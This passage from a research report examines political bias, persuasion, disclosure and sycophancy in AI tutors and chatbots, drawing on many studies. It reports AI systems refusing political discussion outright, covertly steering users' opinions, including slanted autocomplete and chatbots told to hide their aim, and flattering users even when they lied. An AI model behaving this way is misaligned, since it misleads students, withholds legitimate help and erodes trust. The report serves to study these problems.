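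These scores depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when GPT-5 regraded a sample, it sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Paired requests also can't show whether a question deserves two sides. A model that argued equally well that smoking does and doesn't cause cancer would get full marks for even-handedness on that pair.

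OpenAI looks for faults in single answers instead. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A GPT-5 model grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts;
- repeating and amplifying the user's political stance;
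- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one;
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure includes replies about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often answers to political questions are biased.

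Both companies wrote the tests for their own models and had their own models do the grading. Anthropic has published its questions and method, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### False balance

A tutor that presents two sides of every question will mislead students about settled ones. American broadcasters faced a similar problem under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required them to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* warns that this kind of neutrality can create false equivalence and give fringe views as much time as mainstream ones.

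Maximum equal approval needs some way to exclude views, because people who think vaccines cause autism would approve of a tutor that included their case. Stray would decide whether to include a view by how many people hold it, or perhaps how many it affects, and not by how good the arguments for it are. So a tutor needn't bring up the flat-earth theory whenever a student asks about the shape of the earth. But if the student believes the theory, Stray would include the best arguments for it, hoping the student would find the arguments for a round earth more convincing. Stray would also include them for everyone if an important policy came to depend on the question.

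Hand's epistemic criterion, which depends on the evidence, suits a tutor better here. If a student thinks vaccines cause autism, the tutor should explain where the idea came from and why people believed it, but present this as the history of a mistake.

Stray and colleagues reply that a dangerous idea with enough believers is already a real controversy, and that shutting those people out could turn them against democracy. They also expect approval to favour accuracy, because people will object when the other side's case is misleading, but they haven't tested this. They chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore support balance on questions where most teachers would want it anyway.

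### Refusals that teach nothing

The easiest way for a tutor to avoid taking sides is to refuse to answer. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions about policies and values. If a chatbot declined to choose, they told it to pick an option, up to five times. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini refused every time, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused often. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, usually chose an option but always added context about the debate.

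A tutor can reasonably refuse to choose an option in a quiz, but it should still discuss the subject. If a student asks about compulsory voting and the tutor replies only that it has no opinions, the student learns nothing about voting and may decide that politics isn't a fit subject for a lesson. A model can handle one kind of political question well and avoid another. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) sorted models' replies by how they handled political questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, presented a range of reasonable views in 98% of its replies to questions about political opinions. But it refused or avoided 23% of a separate set of questions about voting, most of which other models answered directly.

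A test that penalised only slant would encourage tutors to refuse contested questions, since a tutor that refused everything would never show slant. That is why OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias and Anthropic reports them alongside its scores for even-handedness. Many people think the Fairness Doctrine had the same effect on broadcasters, who found it easier to drop a controversial subject than to cover both sides.

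### Who chooses the sides

An answer can be fair to two sides and still leave out a third. On compulsory voting, for example, some people would keep voting voluntary but make election day a public holiday. Others would accept compulsion only if the ballot paper had a box for "none of these". Stray thinks it may only be practical to survey three to five groups on each question, so somebody has to decide which groups to include.

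Stray and colleagues suggest using the distribution of opinion to decide which positions to include. If a tutor has room for four positions, it should represent any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. This is clearer than leaving the choice to a developer's judgment, but a religious minority of 5% might never see its view in an answer.

Once a group is included, equal approval gives it the same weight as a much larger one. Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal sides alike protects whoever already has power. Stray and colleagues answer that the smaller group is often the weaker one, so equal weight helps it. They add that the sides usually disagree about who has power.

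In most of their tests, developers assume that the sides are liberal and conservative. That works for some issues, but Stray and colleagues found that Americans' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they leaned left or right overall. A tutor could pass a left-right test and still treat one side of those disputes badly.

Taking a middle position doesn't solve the problem either. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in which six models wrote more than 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics, including opinion pieces and social media posts. Five of the models tended to end up near the centre and favoured no particular party. This is better than open support for one party, but it is still a political position. A tutor with the same habit might end every discussion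 of compulsory voting by suggesting a very small fine for not voting. Most of GPT's texts were neutral and balanced, which is more useful in a classroom.

### Countries and languages

Students in different countries may get different accounts of the same dispute. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who found that models answered differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. A student who asks in only one language won't see the other answer.

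Stray thinks everyone should get the same answer to that question. Maximum equal approval will produce a shared answer only if the survey includes people from both countries. If a developer surveyed only Armenians, almost all respondents would be on the same side, and a one-sided answer would get very high approval.

A good tutor would vary its treatment of domestic questions somewhat by country. In Australia, opponents of compulsory voting want to repeal a century-old law, while in Britain supporters want to introduce one. But OpenAI developed its test on American English. Its early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are similar elsewhere, though the sides and the arguments may differ.

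Balance between countries is also hard to define. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports that chatbots are more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones. Equal criticism would be a poor goal, because leaders don't all behave equally well. But one possible cause of the difference is that journalists in democracies can publish more criticism for models to learn from. If so, a student comparing two governments might think better of the one that censors its press.

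### Answers that change when the student pushes

Nearly all the chatbots in the Brookings test, apart from Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave in and chose an answer after one or two reminders. The main exception was a question about how warmly they felt towards Democrats and Republicans, for which nearly every chatbot rated both parties 50 out of 100 or declined to answer. Students can easily repeat a question, and a tutor that first declines to give a verdict on compulsory voting and then gives one makes things worse, because the student may take the verdict for the tutor's real opinion.

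A student's tone can affect a tutor's answers even without repetition. OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral questions but a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones, and angry liberal questions affected them most. Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides also rated answers to charged questions lower. Teenagers don't always phrase political questions calmly, so a tutor tested only on neutral wording might do worse in class.

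Answers can also shift towards a student's views when the student hasn't pushed at all. In the last days before the American midterm elections in November 2026, researchers at Princeton sent questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies then rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results in which answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party with memory on, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale.

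Few users would notice such a small shift. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The slant seemed to come from what each answer emphasised. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots were similarly reluctant to endorse a party in Spain, although Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to state a preference. Counting endorsements would therefore miss most of the slant the Princeton researchers measured.

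A tutor that remembers a student's trouble with fractions can help her more. But it may also remember that her mother is a union organiser, and choose examples for a lesson on strikes to suit the views it assumes she holds. The next section covers how much this kind of agreement affects what users believe.

### From chatbots to tutors

These audits apply to tutors only in part, because most tutors add their own system prompt to a general model. The Princeton researchers criticise other audits for testing models through the API, the connection software developers use, because ordinary users get a product with extra instructions and memory. That criticism applies less to tutors, since developers usually build them through the API and Anthropic's public chatbot is for adults only. The score for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt may therefore be a better guide to a school tutor's starting point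 than a score for the chatbot, though the developer's own prompt could improve or ruin the tutor's balance.

A general model can also change after a school has checked it. Brookings reports that in July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day a new version answered low birth rates. Grok was also the model that stood out in the Swedish study, on migration, crime and gender.

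In December 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced that they planned to bring Grok to more than a million students in the country's public schools. The audits of ordinary Grok can't show how a version made for those schools would treat contested questions, but they give the government a good reason to test that version and to retest it after every update.

The biggest gap in these audits is that nearly all of them examine answers, essays or quiz choices, while a non-directive tutor mostly asks questions. Colbert and Wang (2025), in *Fairness in Formative AI*, came closer to testing a tutor's questions. They studied SAM, a Socratic research coach that the College Board was developing for AP Seminar, a college-level course in American high schools. They wanted to know whether students who chose sensitive topics would get easier or harder questions than those who chose safe ones.

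A language model invented a sensitive and a safe topic for each of 47 themes. For the theme "home", the sensitive topic was the effect of home ownership on wealth inequality, and the safe one was smart-home technology and energy use. The model then wrote samples of student work on each topic, and SAM produced five opening questions for every sample. An expert who didn't know which topics counted as sensitive rated the thinking each question required, from 1 for recalling a fact to 4 for extended reasoning. Across 282 sets of questions about students' lists of sources, the average rating was 2.152 for sensitive topics and 2.153 for safe ones.

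Much of this equality comes from SAM's instructions, which set out five types of question to ask in a fixed order and gave examples that SAM often followed closely. This consistency is an easy way to prevent one sort of unfairness. But the study covered only opening questions, and Colbert and Wang expect follow-up questions, which depend on what the student says, to make up more than half of a real conversation. A real student may also write things that a model imitating one would not.

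Equally demanding questions can still push students in one direction. The expert noticed five questions that asked how the research might change if the student added sources from the perspective of a particular ethnic, religious or political group. Such questions could broaden a student's reading, but they could also suggest that everyone in the group thinks alike. All five were about sensitive topics, but five are too few to establish a pattern, and the expert hadn't been looking for bias.

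SAM also asked whether the student could think of alternatives to the death penalty that might address the concerns of both supporters and opponents. This question invites the student to replace the death penalty, even though it sounds even-handed. A fair tutor would balance it by also asking, for example, whether any safeguards could meet the opponents' objections if the penalty were kept. The complexity ratings couldn't reveal this imbalance, because both questions might require the same amount of thought.

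Developers could find such problems by adapting their existing methods. They could simulate two students, one in favour of compulsory voting and one against, and have each talk to the tutor for twenty minutes. People on each side could then read both conversations and say whether the tutor challenged the two students equally hard, and whether it put their side's case as well as they would have themselves.

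## Experiments on how AI changes beliefs, and whether disclosure helps

Readers from both sides can judge whether a tutor's questions look fair, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the conversation changes what people believe. Researchers have run many such experiments with ordinary chatbots, nearly all on adults. They typically ask people to rate their opinion from 0 to 100, have them talk to a model, and ask again.

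### Influence without an instruction to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested models that nobody had told to persuade, which makes it relevant to tutors whose developers don't intend to change anyone's politics. While Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump in 2024, 935 registered American voters divided 100 points between the two candidates. Then 695 of them had five exchanges about politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240, the control group, wrote their own thoughts on political questions without AI.

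Among those who talked to a model, average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, each model added between 1.5 and 2.3 points. The gap between the shares of people leaning towards Biden and towards Trump widened more, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, because a small change in support is enough to make an undecided person lean one way. About 24% of the undecided participants moved to Biden.

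The models differed in how openly they favoured Biden. Llama 3 was the most partisan, and it moved undecided voters the most but Trump supporters the least. Some Trump supporters complained about the slant and came away liking Biden less. The groups were small, so the differences between models may be due to chance, but they fit the idea that people resist a slant they can see.

Potter and colleagues can't say what caused the shift. In a separate test, 18 models refused 36% of requests for the negative effects of Biden's policies and 17% of the same requests about Trump's, so selective omission may have contributed. Better arguments may have too, and a shift alone isn't proof of bias, as Stray argued. Stray also notes that the models' instructions asked for their "own subjective thoughts", a request that a careful developer would leave out of a tutor's prompt.

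*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) found a similar effect with policy issues. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 points on average towards that model's measured position, and those who followed politics closely were no less affected. The study also compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often expressed strongly partisan positions on particular topics, which cancelled out in the average. A tutor that scores as centrist could therefore still show a marked slant in a lesson on immigration.

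Unlike these experiments, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) varied the AI's instructions to see whether an intention to persuade makes a difference. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, then discussed it with GPT-4. The researchers varied either the AI's instructions or what they told participants about the conversation. The 1,290 participants' belief averaged about 82 points at the start.

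| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: AI has to persuade, using reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| AI has to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI has to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The AI that only had to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as the one that had to persuade them. It still presented facts and counterarguments, and these seem to explain most of the change, because the AI that couldn't use them changed beliefs much less. In a second experiment, belief fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

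Two opposite instructions had much the same effect, which is a good reason to judge a tutor by what it does and not only by what its developers intend. Costello and colleagues were correcting false beliefs, so the change was welcome. But a tutor that gave students only the facts favouring one side of the debate on compulsory voting would probably persuade many of them too, even if its prompt told it just to inform.

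### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, also suggests that AI persuades through facts. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterward, participants' opinions were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

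When the researchers asked people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight ways of persuading. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. But the focus on facts made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. A student who trusts an answer because it contains many facts may therefore be trusting a less accurate one.

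Information about the user helped much less. Giving models a person's initial opinion, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added only about 0.4 points. This is mildly reassuring about tutors that remember their students, though a tutor might learn much more about a child over several years than a few survey answers provide.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive in text conversations than skilled human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. A teacher who argued for a view in class would probably have less effect on each student than a good model arguing for the same view, and the model can talk to every student separately.

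Students may also be easier to persuade than the adults in these studies, because they have had less time to form opinions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people with weaker initial beliefs moved further towards the AI's position, and detailed answers in a neutral or confident tone had more effect than other answers. Costello and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among people who trusted AI more, so a tutor may more easily persuade a student who sees it as an authority.

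### Suggested words

A tutor can also influence students by supplying their wording, as study mode did with the Edutopia tester's essay on social media. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had already studied the effect of such help on the same question in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest text saying either that social media is good or that it is bad.

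People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in their posts. Some of this was convenience, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted opinion by about 0.2 SD in each direction.

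Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of writers thought its suggestions were unbalanced when the slant matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when it didn't. People seem to judge balance by their own views, so asking students is a poor way to find out whether a tutor was fair.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the assistant's effect came simply from giving people arguments they hadn't thought of, using a different topic, standardised tests in education. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that some of the 1,485 participants read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, while others saw suggestions with the same slant as they typed. The suggestions had the stronger effect, shifting views by nearly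 half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the AI's view.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspect that people partly work out what they think from what they just wrote, though the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

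Suggesting words to a student can therefore be riskier than asking for the student's own. The question "Why do you think so?" suggests no wording, but a half-written sentence with blanks to fill does, and ready-made prompts that students can click, like Khanmigo's, might too. In a maths lesson, such prompts don't harm students' opinions. On a contested question, a tutor that offers three prompts supporting one side and one supporting the other could have some of the effect of a slanted writing assistant, although none of these studies tested clickable prompts.

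### Explanations framed as questions

If facts and suggested sentences can persuade people, questions might seem safer. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with AI questions. Its 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, and some got the relevant information framed as a question.

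Suppose the statement is "Australia has compulsory voting and high turnout, so Australians must know a lot about politics." An AI could explain that turnout doesn't measure knowledge, or it could ask, "If more people vote, does it follow that they know more about politics?" Participants who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than those who got explanations or no help.

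Although the topics were contested, the questions had settled answers. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on anyone's politics, so a tutor can ask supporters and opponents of compulsory voting the same question. The experiment therefore supports steering students towards a flaw in an argument, but it has little bearing on steering them towards a view. The AI in the experiment was also always right. If it had pointed to a flaw that wasn't there, a well-framed question might have misled people more than an explanation would, since they would have found the supposed flaw for themselves.

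The experiment most relevant to non-directive tutors would keep the facts the same and vary only the questions. One group might answer three questions about the problems of low turnout, and another three questions about the right not to vote. No study described here did this. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest by testing "deep canvassing", in which canvassers listen without judging and ask people about their own experiences. Models told to use it persuaded people less than models simply told to be persuasive. This suggests that gentle questioning by an AI is not especially persuasive, but the models could also argue, and deep canvassing differs from asking a series of loaded questions.

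Research on memory is more concerning. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* says that false memories can form through suggestion and repeated questioning, and reports that a chatbot can produce them by slipping slight misinformation into a conversation. This tests the effect of false content more than the choice of questions, but a question can also contain a claim. For example, "How would you protect the poor voters who are shut out by voluntary voting?" assumes that voluntary voting shuts poor voters out, and a student who answers it has accepted that claim without examining it.

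### What a tutor can disclose

Since people rarely notice a slant, telling them about it looks like an obvious remedy. But a tutor can be open about several different things, and they don't all protect students equally. For a tutor that discusses compulsory voting, they might look like this:

| What the tutor discloses | Example of a notice |
|---|---|
| That it is an AI | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." |
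| What view it tends to take | "My answers on this subject tend to favour compulsory voting." |
| What its developers told it to do | "My instructions are to question you and not give a verdict." |
| How it is influencing the student now | "My last three questions were all about problems with voluntary voting." |

Researchers have tested AI labels more thoroughly than other forms of disclosure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 American adults read a message arguing for one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support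 rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the AI label reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points.

Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label failed. Unlike readers overall, older readers responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human. The AI label included the word "expert", which may have made it more flattering than a plain label.

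Other experiments have found that people think less of AI-labelled text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which the label made little difference for messages tailored to the reader's personality. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't always match its effect on their opinions, so someone can rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

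Students using an AI tutor normally know that it is an AI, but those in the Eedi trial knew only that their tutors might be using AI. Honesty is reason enough to tell students when AI is involved, and England's standards rule out deception, but the evidence gives no reason to expect that students who know will be harder to persuade.

A notice about the tutor's view would give students more information, but there is less evidence about it. In a second experiment with 1,097 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the writing task, and others immediately after it, that the assistant's suggestions were biased. Dolan reports that neither message reduced the shift in opinion. This was surprising because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. None of the studies tested a tutor that stated its own view on a contested question and then kept asking about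 it, as Warnick and Smith's soft-directive teacher would.

A developer may also not know what view to disclose. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that a model's slant can differ from topic to topic, so a general label such as "moderate" could reassure students about topics on which they should be careful. To give an accurate notice, the developer would have to audit each subject separately and repeat the audits whenever the model changed.

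The results for disclosing an AI's instructions conflict. Costello and colleagues told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and beliefs fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of more than about half the effect, so it might have missed a reduction of a quarter. A weaker effect would not necessarily have been better for these participants, since the AI was giving them good evidence against false beliefs.

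*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a much fuller disclosure. Before the conversation, one group saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to a chatbot. Another group read the chatbot's full instructions and learned which policy position it was meant to make them support, that it would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade them, and that it had been told to hide its aim. Throughout the conversation, a banner warned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. Disclosing the aim reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect.

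This is the best evidence that disclosure can help. It doesn't show which part of it helped, because participants learned the chatbot's view, aim and methods together and had a constant reminder. Learning that the chatbot was hiding something may have alarmed them more than its aim did, and a tutor with an honest prompt would have no such secret to disclose.

Publishing a tutor's instructions protects students from slant only if the slant comes from those instructions. The models in Potter and colleagues' experiment were not told to favour Biden, so a voter who read their prompt would not have learned that they did. Prompts are still worth publishing, because a developer who knows that teachers will read a prompt is less likely to put a political aim in it.

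In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose books using search results or an AI, which in some versions covertly promoted sponsored titles. Labels like those online shops already use weren't enough to make people notice the persuasion. When the researchers explained everything afterwards, the share of people who wanted to keep their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Some may have had good reasons to like their book, but the result shows that an explanation given after the choice can have little effect.

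None of the experiments tested notices about what the tutor is doing at the moment. These could be the most useful to students, because a notice could point to the questions that are leading the student and suggest what is missing. The banner in the experiment on full disclosure was always visible, but it stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need an intervention "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions", but the team hasn't yet tried it.

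Fixed disclaimers don't seem to make people more alert when a text uses persuasive tactics. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), highly educated participants read paragraphs with or without appeals to urgency, authority and social proof. They reported that disclaimers influenced them almost equally in both cases, with averages of 3.26 and 3.23. These ratings are self-reported, and the co-writing experiments show that people can be wrong about what influenced them.

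A notice about current influence would also be hard to build. If a model is slanted without its developers' knowledge, they can't rely on it to report its own slant. A second program could read the conversation and warn the student when, for example, four questions in a row had challenged the same side. But it would also need to recognise when such a run was fair, since a tutor might reasonably spend ten minutes on the weak points of a one-sided essay.

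### When the tutor only agrees

A tutor can also fail by influencing the student too little. One cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the merits of what they say. If a student writes that compulsory voting is wrong because most people are too stupid to vote, a sycophantic tutor praises the point and asks for another reason, so the student keeps a bad argument and becomes more confident in it.

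*AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) describes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford on how common chatbot flattery is and what effects it has. The researchers compared people's verdicts on personal conflicts described on Reddit with those of 11 popular models. The models were about 50% more likely than people to say that the writer had done the right thing, even when the writer had lied or broken the law. Telling the models to use a neutral tone didn't stop them from justifying what the writers had done.

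Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 adults each. In one, people assessed advice that was either sycophantic or closer to human judgment, and in the other they talked to a chatbot about a conflict. In both, people who got the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and somewhat less willing to apologise or compromise. They also tended to find it more helpful and trustworthy, so training a tutor on students' ratings may make it more sycophantic.

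The evidence on students is much thinner. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in New York, told Sparks that pupils who use chatbots have become less willing to sort out problems with one another. A teacher is well placed to notice such a change, but she can't tell whether chatbots caused it or children who avoid their classmates are more drawn to chatbots. Cheng's experiments also concerned personal conflicts, and people may react differently when a tutor praises a weak essay. Sparks reports that the researchers sensibly advise teaching students to ask an AI explicitly for the other person's perspective.

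Sycophancy and political slant can occur together. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, 42 Biden supporters remarked that the model had mostly agreed with them, compared with six Trump supporters. A tutor that behaved this way would challenge one side's weak arguments but not the other's.

Most persuasion experiments measure movement towards the AI's position, so they would miss the harm done by a tutor that agreed with everyone. Such a tutor would leave supporters of compulsory voting in favour and opponents against, perhaps more firmly than before, and the average opinion would not change. To detect the harm, researchers would have to test whether students could still answer an objection.

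### What experiments on children would have to measure

The participants in these studies were mostly paid adults who spent a few minutes with an AI. The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is long for this field. A child might use the same tutor for homework from the age of eight to eighteen, while her ability to weigh arguments is still developing. Claims about how this would affect her are largely inferred from studies of adults who used an AI for far less time.

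The inference could be wrong in either direction. Small pushes might add up over hundreds of conversations, especially if they all point the same way. They might also fade between conversations, or matter little beside the opinions of parents, friends and teachers. The records from Tennessee suggest that many students might never take in enough of the tutor's words to be influenced by them.

In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake, discuss them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judge new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. But unaided performance on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, a decline that a single session couldn't have shown.

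The chatbot may have taught people to rely on it. However, everyone in the study used it, so without a comparison group we can't tell whether scores would have fallen anyway because of boredom or harder items. Each unaided test also used only four new items. Rani and colleagues separately measured people's accuracy on new items before the chatbot helped them in that session, and found no significant change. We can safely conclude only that a month of correct answers from a persuasive chatbot didn't make people better at judging for themselves.

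A study of non-directive tutors could borrow the idea of testing people alone on new material. Researchers might randomly assign classes to one of three versions of a tutor for at least a school year. The first would ask questions and present the main positions, the second would also state and defend a view, and the third would explain the positions without asking questions. All the classes would discuss the same contested questions with access to the same facts.

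Researchers would need to measure more than average opinion. If ten students in a class came to support compulsory voting and ten others turned against it, the average wouldn't move, although twenty students had changed their minds. Researchers would also need to measure whether opinions in a class became more alike, and whether they converged on the view the model tends to express.

In the more important tests, students would work without the tutor on a question the class had never discussed. They could put the case for the side they reject, and people on that side could judge whether it was fair. They could read a one-sided set of questions and say what was missing. They could also read a strong new argument and a weak one against their own opinion, to see whether only the strong one moved them. A student who resists both arguments hasn't become a better judge of them. The same test would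 show whether a disclosure notice makes students more discerning or only more suspicious. Testing them again a year later would show whether any gain had lasted.

Such a study would need about 3,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift in opinion, roughly the size that Potter and colleagues found, assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. It would need fewer if it measured opinions at the start, and more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual students to each group. Detecting effects on the reasoning tests might take fewer students if those effects were larger.

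Testing slanted questions would also raise an ethical problem, because few parents would agree to a year of them on a current political issue. Researchers could instead use a single lesson on a minor issue that students had no opinion about, such as whether a town should replace its statues every fifty years. Half the students would get questions slanted one way and half the other, and both would get the same facts. Afterwards, the two groups could compare questions and try to work out what each set left out.
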